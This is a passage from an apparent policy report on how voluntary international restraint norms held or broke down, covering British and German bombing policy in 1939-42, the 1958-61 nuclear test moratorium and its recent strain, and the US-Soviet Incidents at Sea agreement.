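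On 14 May German bombers destroyed a large part of Rotterdam, and reports of 30,000 civilian casualties reached London. The next day, after a long debate, the Cabinet authorised attacks on industrial targets in Germany's Ruhr region. Almost a hundred bombers set out that night but did very little damage.

The British Chiefs of Staff prepared a scale of bombing policies in July 1939. At the lowest level, aircraft would attack only warships at sea. The second level added military units and their establishments, and the third added targets "as closely related as possible" to these, such as oil plants. At the fourth level, Britain would attack whatever would most weaken the German war effort, however many civilians died. On 15 May 1940 the Cabinet moved from the second level to the third.

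The British government acted on a partly mistaken view of the bombing of Rotterdam, which ministers took to be the start of a campaign against cities. Sallagar reports a postwar count of 980 dead. The city was under siege, and the German commander on the spot had requested dive bombers to support his assault. When surrender seemed close, he tried to call off the attack, and as heavier bombers approached he had red flares fired to turn them back. At least half of the crews missed or ignored the signal. Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, and his subordinate Albert Kesselring later testified that they had not known about the surrender talks, though Sallagar thinks they were probably lying. Their conduct may well have been criminal without being the start of a campaign against cities.

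Sallagar also believes that Britain would eventually have begun strategic bombing even if Germany had not bombed Rotterdam, because France was collapsing and Britain had few other means of attacking Germany. If so, the misreading affected the timing of the decision more than the decision itself.

### London and Berlin

In his directive of 1 August 1940 for the air offensive against Britain, Hitler reserved for himself the decision to carry out "terror attacks" as reprisals. On the night of 24 August, about a dozen German aircraft dropped bombs on London. Their targets were aircraft factories and oil tanks outside the city, and the crews had probably lost their way. The British assumed the bombing was deliberate. The RAF's Bomber Command attacked Berlin the following night and returned three times by the end of the month.

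On 30 August Hitler's headquarters learned that he had permitted an all-out attack on London. In a speech on 4 September he threatened to "rub out" British cities. The assault began on 7 September, with about 300 bombers in the late afternoon and another 250 after dark. It killed roughly a thousand people in the first day and night. By the end of the year 13,596 people had died in Greater London.

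The British side of this escalation can be described fairly well as reciprocity running out of control, with each government punishing what it took to be the other's breach. Sallagar rejects that description for the German side. On 30 June, eight weeks before the first raid on Berlin, General Alfred Jodl of Hitler's military staff drafted a plan for periodic terror attacks on Britain "proclaimed as reprisals". The British raids therefore gave German planners a pretext for something they already had in mind. Sallagar thinks the British were wrong to assume that the enemy shared their idea of a reprisal as a measured answer to a particular act.

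Sallagar argues that Hitler launched a spectacular attack on London so that he could drop his plan to invade Britain without losing face. In his account, Hitler had advertised the invasion to frighten Britain into a settlement, had little intention of landing against real opposition, and faced ridicule as the season passed. The best evidence is a note of a conference on 14 September, in which Hitler agreed that he should cancel the invasion only at a moment of great success in the air, to avoid losing prestige. But that conference took place a week after the assault began. Sallagar concedes that no record survives of how Hitler reached the decision to attack London, so this part of his account is an informed guess. Jodl's memorandum is much firmer evidence that reprisal was not the only reason for the attack.

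### How small steps wore the rule away

Each of Germany's main escalations followed from a single decision, but Sallagar traces the change in British policy through a series of orders over almost two years.

| Date | What British bombers were to attack |
|---|---|
| September 1939 | Strictly military objectives "in the narrowest sense" |
| 15 May 1940 | Industrial targets in the Ruhr, including oil and communications |
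| 20 June 1940 | A wider range of targets, including German forests, with incendiaries |
| 30 October 1940 | Industrial objectives in large towns, where raids would most affect the population |
| February 1942 | The morale of civilians, and of industrial workers in particular |

The table omits one of the most important steps, the move to night bombing, because it concerned the safety of aircrews. German fighters had inflicted heavy losses on British bombers during daylight missions in December 1939, and by April 1940 the RAF had decided to use its heavier bombers mainly at night. Crews could rarely find a factory in the dark, let alone hit it. Photographs later showed that a night attack in March on a German air base on the island of Sylt had failed badly. The official historian Noble Frankland, whom Sallagar quotes, concluded that night operations led inevitably to attacks on whole towns.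 Ministers could still honestly believe that they had approved raids on factories while the crews were scattering bombs over the surrounding streets.

By the summer of 1940 the Air Ministry was warning Bomber Command not to let night bombing "degenerate into mere indiscriminate action". In September Charles Portal, who then led the command, argued that since raids on industry would kill civilians anyway, killing them should become an aim. His counterpart on the Air Staff, Richard Peirse, accepted the deaths only as a by-product of hitting a military target. The October directive was a compromise between them, and the bombs would have fallen in much the same places whichever view had prevailed.

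When the Cabinet made civilian morale the main aim of the bombing in 1942, it was largely approving what its bombers were already doing. Sallagar argues that political leaders prefer to take unpleasant decisions by omission, and that gradual change spared British ministers a painful choice. He says they believed in May 1940 that they could stop whenever they liked, but then found that they could not return to precise attacks because their bombers were incapable of them, while ending the offensive altogether seemed likely to prolong the war.

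The drift was partly conscious. In December 1940 the War Cabinet knowingly approved a concentrated attack on the centre of a German town in reply to raids such as that on Coventry, and the RAF bombed Mannheim on the night of the 16th. Sallagar also worked mainly from secondary sources, and he acknowledged that studying a single case in which restraint failed was bound to bias his conclusions. His account shows how a rule can erode through small steps, but not how often such steps end in a failure of restraint.

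### What American opinion was worth

If concern for their reputation made governments keep their pledges, the effect should have been strongest while they needed outsiders to think well of them. The most important outsider was the United States, which stayed neutral until December 1941 and was Britain's main hope for supplies.

Before the war, British planners had hoped, without much confidence, that concern for world opinion might deter Hitler from bombing cities. They were also careful about their own image. In December 1939 Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, proposed mining neutral Norway's waters and asked his colleagues to consider the effect on Britain's reputation. He concluded that neutral countries would forgive a technical breach of international law as long as it involved no inhumanity. By that reasoning, bombing civilians would have damaged Britain's reputation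 more than breaking a rule about territorial waters, whatever the legal status of either rule.

In the summer of 1940, concern for American opinion, which had been a reason for Britain to show restraint, began to be a reason to attack. A growing number of Americans wanted to keep weapons at home for their own rearmament, and Roosevelt needed to show them that Britain would go on fighting and make good use of what it received. Bomber Command was the only force that could strike directly at Germany. The British government still cared what Americans thought, but it came to need a reputation for determination more than one for keeping promises about bombing. This is one of the exceptions that Guzman's theory allows.

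Foreign opinion restrained Berlin less from the start. After the Polish campaign, Germany showed neutral audiences *Baptism of Fire*, a film made from newsreels, to impress them with the ruthlessness of its forces. Having advertised that ruthlessness, it had little to lose by confirming it. Sallagar thinks that by the time of the assault on London, Hitler had accepted that the United States would eventually enter the war, though not before 1941 or 1942. He therefore already expected the worst consequence of losing American goodwill, and did not expect it soon.

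Even so, German leaders wanted an excuse. On 10 May 1940 German aircraft had bombed the German city of Freiburg, apparently by accident, and German propaganda blamed the British for years. German leaders also presented the attack on London as revenge. They evidently still believed that some people, perhaps mainly Germans, cared which side had started the bombing.

### Whether the pledge restrained anyone

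Much of the record supports the sceptical view that the promises of 1939 had no effect, because both sides had military reasons to hold back and stopped holding back when those reasons ran out.

Germany and Britain had both planned to restrict bombing before they made the pledge. A German war plan of 1937 required the war minister's special consent for air attacks on targets of mainly political importance, such as Paris. A 1938 plan for invading Czechoslovakia left the decision on retaliatory raids against the population to Hitler personally. During the Munich crisis that autumn, the RAF ordered its bombers to attack only obviously military objectives and to give Germany no excuse for bombing civilians. Roosevelt asked both governments for something they already intended to do for the time being. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom found the same pattern in treaties that states keep because the terms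 demand little of them.

Britain's conduct after the fall of Poland supports the same conclusion. The pledge was conditional, and the British had good reason to think that Germany had broken it within weeks. Their government could have claimed that it was no longer bound, but chose not to. British bombers stayed away from German factories that winter, probably for some reason other than a belief that the pledge was still in force.

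Britain's restraint between 10 and 15 May 1940 is harder to explain by convenience alone. Bombing Germany now had an urgent military purpose, and the Cabinet's conditions for it had been met, yet ministers waited until they believed that Germany had massacred civilians in the west. They may have waited because they took seriously their promise not to go first. But fear of retaliation alone would have produced the same decision on the same day, because Rotterdam convinced ministers that German bombers would soon attack British cities whatever Britain did.

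By the autumn of 1940 fear of retaliation could no longer explain much of Britain's restraint, since Germany was already attacking London every night. When Germany began dropping naval mines on the city by parachute, with no means of aiming them, Churchill wanted to answer in kind. He recalled meeting "many conscientious scruples", and a month later he was still pressing his case against moral and technical objections. The moral objections came from an older conviction among British officers, and could hardly have rested on a mutual pledge that Germany had openly abandoned. In 1928 the heads of the army and navy had opposed plans to bomb an enemy's industrial workers, partly because they thought it wrong to make war on civilians and partly because Britain would be especially vulnerable if others did the same.

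Good evidence that the pledge itself restrained ministers would be minutes in which they cited their promise as the reason for rejecting a raid they thought both useful and safe. The closest example is their five-day hesitation in May 1940. The evidence is weaker still for Germany, because Hitler planned reprisals before there had been any attack to avenge. Neither side dropped poison gas on the other's cities, but that restraint needs a separate explanation.

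The wording of the British promise had one practical effect. "Strictly military objectives in the narrowest sense" set a limit that officers could recognise, so crossing it took a Cabinet decision. The formula that replaced it, "as closely related as possible", set no such limit, because almost anything in an industrial city supports a war in some way. After May 1940, commanders could move from oil plants towards whole towns without reaching a point where they clearly had to ask permission.

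## The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

From November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons, though no treaty required them to. The pause ended during a confrontation over Berlin, when the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing and did so two days later. Unlike the bombing pledges of 1939, the moratorium broke down in peacetime.

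### Three separate declarations

Testing had become unpopular by the mid-1950s because explosions in the open air scattered radioactive dust, known as fallout, over long distances. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, count 231 atmospheric tests by the three powers between 1953 and 1958. President Dwight Eisenhower worried that testing hurt his country's image. In 1954 he told his advisers that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", and that accepting a pause could put the Russians on the spot. His defence and atomic energy officials wanted to keep testing to maintain the American lead.

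On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests. Eisenhower replied in a *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958) that the Soviet Union had just finished an unusually intense series and had reserved the right, in the "small type" of its announcement, to test again if the United States went ahead with tests it had already planned. The two leaders still agreed to hold a conference of scientists in Geneva that summer to work out whether governments could detect one another's tests.

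The day after the scientists finished, Eisenhower made his own offer in the *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958). If the other nuclear powers agreed to negotiate a ban with international controls, the United States would stop testing for one year from the start of the talks, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The pause could then continue year by year, as long as an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

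Khrushchev accepted the date for the talks, 31 October, but not the moratorium. All three governments carried out last-minute tests in September and October, and the Soviet Union continued testing for a few days after the talks began. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower declared that these Soviet tests relieved the United States of any obligation. Despite the lapse, he continued the American pause "for the time being". He expected Britain to do the same and hoped the Soviet Union would follow, which it did.

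The three governments had never accepted a common text. The Soviet Union took the rule to be that it should not test first. As late as 21 June 1961, Khrushchev told a Moscow rally that his country would resume testing as soon as the United States did, according to *An unearthly spectacle*, Wellerstein's (2021) history of the largest Soviet bomb.

### What the instruments could detect

The Geneva scientists concluded that a network of 170 control posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons. The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons. The scientists left open who would staff the posts and who would decide whether to send inspectors when a tremor might have been an earthquake or a bomb. The governments never settled these questions, so nobody built the network, and each side had to rely on its own instruments.

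New data soon made agreement harder. After analysing a series of underground tests from late 1958, the US Air Force concluded that explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Washington announced this in January 1959 and asked for more inspections. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that the change would look to the Soviets like "a breach of faith". The Soviets rightly disputed the figures. The Air Force had greatly overestimated the number of small earthquakes in the Soviet Union, but according to Burr and Montford its work was so secret that the error took several years to come to light.

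Edward Teller, who directed an American weapons laboratory and opposed a ban, argued that a government could also muffle an underground explosion so that only a fraction of its energy reached distant seismographs. Eisenhower hoped that inspectors would open up Soviet society as well as detect tests, and Khrushchev later wrote that the inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

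A small underground test might have gone unnoticed. In April 1961 American intelligence agencies wrote a secret estimate on whether the Soviets were cheating, and that September they still considered the question open. But no government could have hidden a series of large explosions in the atmosphere.

### How the terms loosened

In 1959 Eisenhower extended the American pause from the end of October to the end of December, overruling his defence and atomic energy officials, as Time magazine reported. The talks had still produced nothing by December. Christian Herter, who had succeeded Dulles, proposed continuing the pause "on a week-to-week basis" while publicly reserving the right to resume testing, according to a *Memorandum of Meeting* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. On 29 December, in his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*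 (1959), Eisenhower said that the United States was now free to test and promised only to announce its intention before doing so.

France never joined the moratorium, and it exploded its first nuclear bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. Because France was an American ally, the test gave Moscow a grievance. In October 1961, Moscow Radio claimed that the United States had obtained test data from France during the moratorium, according to *New Russian Test Biggest Yet*, a news report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past.

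The three powers nearly replaced the pause with a treaty. By the spring of 1960 they had agreed in outline to ban all but small underground tests and to place a moratorium on those, but they still had to settle the number of inspections and the length of the moratorium. On 1 May the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, and the summit that might have settled both points collapsed.

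By August 1961 American officials were preparing for the possibility of testing again. The Office of the Historian's *August 1961* lists a secret one-page paper on a possible announcement, along with comments on it by Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. Seaborg's comments are dated a week before the Soviet Union's own announcement.

### Why the Soviet Union resumed

On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government abandoned the moratorium, claiming that the Americans were about to start testing underground. A week later the American intelligence agencies gave their own explanation for the decision in a secret paper, the Office of the Historian's *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (1961).

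The agencies believed that the Soviet military's technical reasons for testing had grown stronger over time. The most urgent was probably the development of missile defences. Soviet designers also wanted to try out very large bombs and light, low-yield ones, and to make weapons that used less nuclear material. This work was unlikely to produce usable weapons within the next few months, so it could not fully explain why Moscow resumed testing when it did. The agencies thought that in the spring Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. By July or August this no longer looked likely.

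The agencies also attributed Khrushchev's decision to resume testing to the dispute over Berlin. He wanted to change the status of West Berlin, which American, British and French forces still occupied deep inside East Germany. He had hoped that threats would bring concessions, but the West responded with military preparations. Since mid-summer he had shown off new aircraft, suspended troop reductions and increased the defence budget, and in the agencies' view none of it had worked. They concluded that he had decided, "probably in late July", to test at sites that had been in preparation for many months in case they were needed.

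The announcement came two days before a conference of neutral states opened in Belgrade. The agencies suggested that Moscow expected the conference to oppose new testing and wanted to act first, because ignoring a fresh condemnation would look worse. They also thought Moscow hoped the shock would make the neutral leaders call for negotiations. A new Western offer at the Geneva talks may also have hurried the announcement, since the moratorium would be harder to abandon once neutral states supported the offer.

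All of this was inference by a rival's intelligence agencies, written within days, but Soviet participants have since confirmed some of it. Drawing on their memoirs, Wellerstein writes that Khrushchev called his weapons scientists to the Kremlin on 10 July and told them that testing would resume in the autumn. Andrei Sakharov, one of the leading bomb designers, objected that more tests were unnecessary. Khrushchev answered that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* adds that Sakharov was the only one who objected openly.

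The decision was therefore at least two weeks older than the agencies thought, which weakens part of their reasoning. By 10 July there had been little time for Khrushchev's other shows of strength to fail, so the tests look more like part of the same campaign than a last resort. The memoirs do support the agencies on motive. People around Khrushchev recalled that he felt he needed to look tough, especially to the new American president, John F. Kennedy, whom he considered weak. Wellerstein calls Berlin the real cause. In his own memoirs, Khrushchev put more weight on pressure from his scientists and generals, a self-serving explanation.

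Veselovsky (2011), a veteran of the weapons programme, gives some support to the official Soviet justification. He writes in his memoir, *TSAR-BOMB IS 50*, that Soviet intelligence had reported that the United States was ready to test in 1961. Seaborg's memorandum suggests that the report had some basis, although Kennedy had not decided to resume testing.

Veselovsky also mentions that the weapons designers had to be ready for tests to start on 1 September. If the government set that date in July, the test schedule is enough to explain an announcement at the end of August. Moscow may still have picked the date with Belgrade in mind, but neither memoir establishes whether it did.

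### When a breach is meant to frighten

The agencies judged that Moscow "clearly intended" to create an impression of the "strength and ruthlessness" with which it would pursue its aims. Moscow accepted that many people would think worse of it, but expected to gain more from their fear. In the compliance condition, damage to a violator's reputation is a loss weighed against the temptation to break the norm. Here some of that damage was part of the temptation, since Khrushchev wanted Western governments to believe he would take risks that a more careful leader would avoid. Breaking a popular promise helped to convince them because it harmed the Soviet Union's reputation.

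The Soviet Union lost goodwill by resuming its tests. Time reported protests by Danish workers and outside the Soviet embassy in London, and an angry cable from an anti-nuclear institute in Tokyo. A Nigerian trade union leader recalled that the Soviets had claimed to stand with Africans against the French tests in the Sahara. But the leaders who met in Belgrade responded much as the agencies thought Moscow had hoped. They appealed to both sides, sending two leaders to Khrushchev and two to Kennedy, although only the Soviets had resumed testing.

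Western governments were less accommodating. The White House (1961) called the announcement "a form of atomic blackmail", and Khrushchev did not get the German peace treaty he wanted. Blandford argues that breaking a security commitment makes a state look dangerous, which fits this episode well, but he treats looking dangerous as a disadvantage to the violator, while Khrushchev was trying to use it. Khrushchev seems to have gained little on Berlin, though nobody can know what the West would have done had he looked less dangerous.

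Kennedy also wanted to look strong. On 3 September he and Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, offered Khrushchev an immediate ban on atmospheric tests and gave him until the 9th to respond. Kennedy ordered underground tests on the 5th, without waiting for the deadline. In a letter to Macmillan that day, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*, he wrote that they had to show "both our friends and our own people" that they were ready. The first of these tests, a small explosion in a Nevada tunnel, followed on 15 September.

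The Soviet breach also made it politically easier for the United States to test in the atmosphere. Until then the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, had recommended starting with tests that would not contaminate the atmosphere, because being first would be politically damaging. In the *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, September 29*, they argued that Soviet atmospheric testing had changed this, and pressed for American atmospheric tests.

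Britain had little wish to resume testing. According to Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, neither its military nor its atomic scientists lobbied hard for tests. Ministers' main reason for testing was political, to support the United States, though they found it convenient to present the tests as a technical necessity. Britain let the Americans use Christmas Island in the Pacific for atmospheric tests, and in return tested underground in Nevada.

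### Preparing while the other side waits

The moratorium covered only explosions. Eisenhower said publicly in 1959 that American weapons research and laboratory work would continue, and Soviet preparations broke no promise either. During the pause, the United States dismantled most of its test facilities in Nevada and the Pacific, while the Soviet Union secretly readied its sites.

By one American count, the Soviet series included 45 explosions in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (equivalent to a million tons of TNT). On 30 October the Soviets exploded a 50-megaton bomb, the most powerful weapon ever tested. By the time the United States conducted its second underground test in mid-September, it had detected eleven Soviet tests. It did not begin its own atmospheric tests until late April 1962. The delay was partly Kennedy's choice. He told Macmillan in September that he had no early atmospheric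 testing in mind. But Seaborg also reported that underground testing was going much more slowly than expected.

Soviet accounts suggest that Moscow had prepared less thoroughly than the size of its test series implies. According to Veselovsky, work on the giant bomb began in earnest only after the July decision. Its designers found old casings in a warehouse, recovered an adapted bomber from the scrapyard, and finished their main calculations six days before the explosion. The Soviet head start seems to have come from sites and design teams that were ready to start, rather than from a stock of finished new bombs.

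In March 1962 Kennedy told Americans that the Soviet test series had given Moscow data to build on in later tests, but not nuclear superiority. He rejected another moratorium without inspections as too dangerous. According to The Harvard Crimson, he also doubted that scientists would keep preparing for tests that might never take place. Earlier that year he had demanded inspection of preparations as well as explosions. In his *Statement by the President on Postponing Underground Testing in Nevada* (1963), he said the United States had "no intention of again accepting an indefinite moratorium", while delaying some tests to help the negotiations.

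A pause that stops only the last, visible step, such as a nuclear explosion or the training of an AI model, favours whichever side can restart faster, so each side has reason to stay ready. A rival can see that readiness as a plan to break the pause, as Moscow apparently saw American preparations in 1961.

### From the breakdown to the treaty of 1963

The two superpowers tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962. Fear of fallout grew, and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made both governments more interested in an agreement, but they still could not agree on the number of inspections. American officials had once asked for 20 a year and later thought 8 to 10 would be enough. Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6, but Khrushchev would not go above 3.

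The solution was to ban only tests that each side could detect without inspectors. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963, prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It still allowed underground tests if their radioactive debris stayed within the testing country's borders. Washington had proposed such a treaty several times since 1959, but Khrushchev had rejected it until the late spring of 1963. Sakharov was among those who urged Soviet leaders to accept it.

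The failed moratorium helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty by showing what unrestricted testing looked like. It also made the Americans unwilling to rely on an uninspected promise to stop underground tests. The treaty therefore allowed these tests, which became routine, and the arms race continued. As a result, it restrained the superpowers less than the moratorium had while it lasted. France and China never signed the treaty, and both continued testing in the atmosphere for years.

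### The moratoria since the 1990s

A new set of voluntary pauses began as the Cold War ended. The United States has not tested since 1992. In 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), along with Russia, China, Britain and France. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions but cannot enter into force until certain named states ratify it, and nine of them have not. It had 179 ratifications in autumn 2026, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026). India and Pakistan tested in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017, but none of the three had signed.

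These pauses are now under more strain than at any time since they began. In October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would resume testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, was prepared to test only if the United States did so first, according to a headline carried by Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026). In February 2026, as the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired, a US official accused China of secretly testing a small weapon in 2020. China called the accusation "outright lies".

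Later that month Christopher Yeaw, the American assistant secretary of state for arms control, explained what an equal basis meant. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, reports that he ruled out a return to huge atmospheric explosions but said the United States would match low-yield tests by China and Russia. He left the timing to Trump. Yeaw's evidence against China was a magnitude 2.75 tremor that he said an underground cavity had probably muffled, the method Teller had warned about in 1958. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test, but that it can only observe explosions equivalent to 500 tons of TNT or more.

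In March the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, complained that Washington still had not made clear whether it would end its moratorium on full nuclear explosions, Magyar Nemzet reported in *Továbbra sem látszik esély arra, hogy hatályba lépjen az Átfogó Atomcsend Szerződés* (2026). On 9 October 2026 Daryl Kimball, head of the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), said in his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that no state was openly violating the treaty and that nobody had independently confirmed the American accusations. He called the challenges to the global moratorium unprecedented.

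The American and Russian testing pauses have lasted more than ten times as long as the moratorium that began in 1958. The simplest explanation is that governments have less to learn from another explosion. They have carried out more than 2,000 tests, over half of them American. In 1961, by contrast, Soviet designers had whole classes of weapons they wanted to try. If so, the pauses have lasted partly because governments had little reason to test, and they are weaker evidence of how the promise would hold under pressure.

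Better detection has probably helped as well. Unlike the 170 posts proposed in 1958, today's monitoring network exists and works, and its detection threshold is about a tenth of the five kilotons that the Geneva scientists hoped to reach for underground tests. A government that wants to cheat must therefore keep its tests very small, and it learns less from them. Because tests below the threshold can escape detection, Washington can accuse China of a test that outsiders can neither confirm nor rule out. Either China has already quietly broken the moratorium, or the United States may end a rule that China was keeping. Kimball wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary confidence-building measures at their old test sites, since the treaty's short-notice inspections are unavailable until it enters into force.

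The signed treaty may also discourage testing somewhat, and Kimball expects Congress and the American public to oppose testing strongly. He also warns that an American test would probably lead other countries to test, which gives Washington a reason to refrain as long as it believes it is ahead.

Russia's war in Ukraine comes closest to showing whether these pauses hold in a crisis. Moscow has made veiled nuclear threats during the war and tried out new nuclear-capable weapons, but it has not openly exploded a nuclear device. This may be because it has found other ways to look dangerous. Putin's promise not to test first is weaker evidence of restraint, because Khrushchev made the same promise less than three weeks before he told his scientists to prepare to resume testing.

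## Rules for warships that meet at sea, 1972 to the present

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for warships and military aircraft that met on the high seas. Many naval officers credit the agreement with making those meetings safer, so it may be a case of restraint that worked. In 2014 the United States, China and other Pacific countries adopted a code that covers much of the same conduct but is not legally binding, and it has a poorer record.

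### How the two navies came to agree

*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders 2012) divides the dangerous encounters of the Cold War into two periods. Until about 1960 most took place in the air, where by one account more than 200 American airmen died. As the Soviet fleet grew, the encounters shifted to the sea. In May 1967 the Soviet destroyer *Besslednyi* collided with the USS *Walker* in the Sea of Japan. According to the Naval Historical Foundation, one observer counted fourteen approaches within 100 yards. A year later a Soviet bomber crashed in the Norwegian Sea while making close passes at an American aircraft carrier, killing its whole crew. Ships deliberately bumped each other, and crews on both sides practised mock attacks.

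The United States proposed talks in March 1968, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders think the fear of escalation probably mattered most in that decision. In 1970 the Soviet navy had held an exercise with more than 200 vessels, and a collision there could have drawn in other ships before anyone ashore could intervene. A Soviet interpreter told the Americans privately that his navy's leaders doubted that some of their young captains were mature or skilled enough. The Soviet Union had also begun sending its own spy ships and aircraft to American coasts, where the US Navy could harass them in return.

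US Navy Secretary John Warner and Soviet Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972. Under its main rules, as the Federation of American Scientists summarises them, captains must avoid collisions, keep out of the other navy's formations and watch its ships only from a safe distance. Crews may not simulate attacks on the other side's ships, launch objects towards them or light up their bridges. Pilots may not simulate attacks on ships or perform aerobatics over them. Each government gives notice of dangerous exercises, usually three to five days ahead. Complaints go through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and the navies meet every year to discuss them. In May 1973 the governments added a protocol that forbade mock attacks on merchant ships and other non-military vessels.

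The agreement sets no minimum distances. The Soviets wanted them, but the Americans insisted on general rules of conduct, as Moss explains in an article for the U.S. Naval Institute. The lack of set distances made a breach harder to prove, since a captain accused of coming too close could answer that he had been in no danger of colliding.

The agreement is legally binding, unlike the norms this report mainly examines. The State Department published it in the official American treaty series as *Prevention of incidents on and over high seas*, which gives the day of signing as the date it entered into force. The Senate never voted on it, so it is not a "treaty" in the sense of the US Constitution, but international law makes no such distinction. The agreement set no penalties and named no court, however, so in practice it has depended on reciprocity and reputation, as non-binding norms do.

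### The Mediterranean in October 1973

The agreement was just over 16 months old when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. The Soviet Union supplied the Arab states, the United States supplied Israel, and both reinforced their fleets in the eastern Mediterranean. By 31 October, 96 Soviet and 60 American ships were in the area. *A Tale of Two Fleets* (Goldstein and Zhukov, 2004) reconstructs the Soviet side of the confrontation from memoirs, interviews and the unpublished diary of Yevgenii Semenov, a senior officer in the Soviet squadron.

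The Soviet squadron had a strong military reason to break the rule against mock attacks. It had almost no air cover and expected American carrier aircraft to destroy it unless it fired first. "We are kamikazes," Semenov had written in January. To fire first, the Soviets had to keep their missiles constantly trained on the carriers. The Americans would have had to destroy the Soviet missile ships before those ships could launch. Washington made the danger worse by keeping its carriers, as a political signal, in a fixed area south of Crete where they were easy to track.

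On 19 October the American commander, Admiral Daniel Murphy, signalled to his Soviet counterpart, Yevgenii Volobuyev, asking him to observe the agreement and stop aiming guns and missiles at American ships. The State Department also complained to Moscow. Volobuyev's staff believed that American jets and helicopters were breaking the rules just as much, but naval headquarters ordered his squadron to comply more closely.

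That order had little lasting effect. On 24 October, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev threatened to intervene alone to enforce a ceasefire, and the United States put its forces on worldwide alert. The fighting on land stopped on the 25th. The next day, the Soviet squadron began intensive exercises that used the American carriers and amphibious ships as targets for simulated attacks. "Everybody's waiting only for a signal," Semenov wrote on 30 October. Tension eased after Washington let the carriers move west that afternoon, and Soviet ships began to disperse on 3 November, although some mock attacks resumed three days later.

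The rules on safe ship-handling seem to have held better. Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, writes that no serious incident occurred between the two navies, "thanks in part" to the agreement. Goldstein and Zhukov describe no collision between them either. But Pedrozo's claim is fair only if a serious incident means a collision or an exchange of fire, because two weeks of simulated missile attacks on aircraft carriers, which the agreement plainly prohibited, would be serious by most standards.

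The agreement probably does not explain even the lack of collisions. During a crisis over Jordan in 1970, before the agreement, the same Soviet squadron loaded missiles onto their launchers in full view of the Americans, and Goldstein and Zhukov mention no collisions then. The risk of general war also gave both sides a much stronger reason to avoid accidents. A commentator in the CIA's *Outcomes of Hypothetical US-Soviet Naval Engagements During the 1973 Middle East Crisis* found it difficult to imagine even three days of intense naval combat that was not part of a general war and did not start one. The agreement's clearest effect was to give Murphy a text to cite, and it won him at most a week of somewhat better behaviour.

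### What the incident counts can prove

Pedrozo, citing an article by a retired American admiral, reports that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s. The Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) notes that Warner, who had negotiated the agreement, credited it with greatly reducing incidents.

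Redden and Saunders describe a marked drop in incidents from late 1968 through 1969 and a rise in 1970, before there was any agreement. A comparison that begins in a bad year therefore exaggerates the improvement. Relations between the superpowers were also improving in 1972, and the American war in Vietnam, which had brought their ships close together, was ending.

Counts also vary with the definition of an incident. According to Bogart (2018), in *Book Review*, David Winkler, the leading historian of the agreement, lists more than 300 reportable incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972. Winkler's book runs to 2016, so that is about seven a year, whereas Pedrozo gives 40 for a single year with the Soviets alone. The disarmament group Global Zero (2018) analysed 331 incidents between Russia and the West, but 142 of them were air intercepts, which do not necessarily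 break any rule.

None of these counts includes meetings that ended without incident, so they cannot show whether the risk per meeting fell. The decline is consistent with the agreement having worked, but the counts would probably have fallen somewhat without it.

### The annual review under strain

Changes in behaviour after a particular complaint are better evidence. Lehman said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at the annual meeting, "those practices stopped". He added that after the Soviets complained, the US Navy had changed how its fighters approached Soviet bombers. Naval officers ran these meetings and kept the agenda narrow. Before the first meeting, the head of the American delegation told his team to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to admit that the Russians could be right.

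The meetings survived two serious tests. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of repeatedly breaking the rules around the USS *Harlan County*, which was observing exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review in Moscow. According to Winkler, in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, a legal adviser objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach and demand renegotiation, and that the review was the proper place to complain. The Americans went to Moscow but declined the more lavish entertainment. In this case, the agreement's legal force visibly affected the conduct of the Americans, the side that felt wronged.

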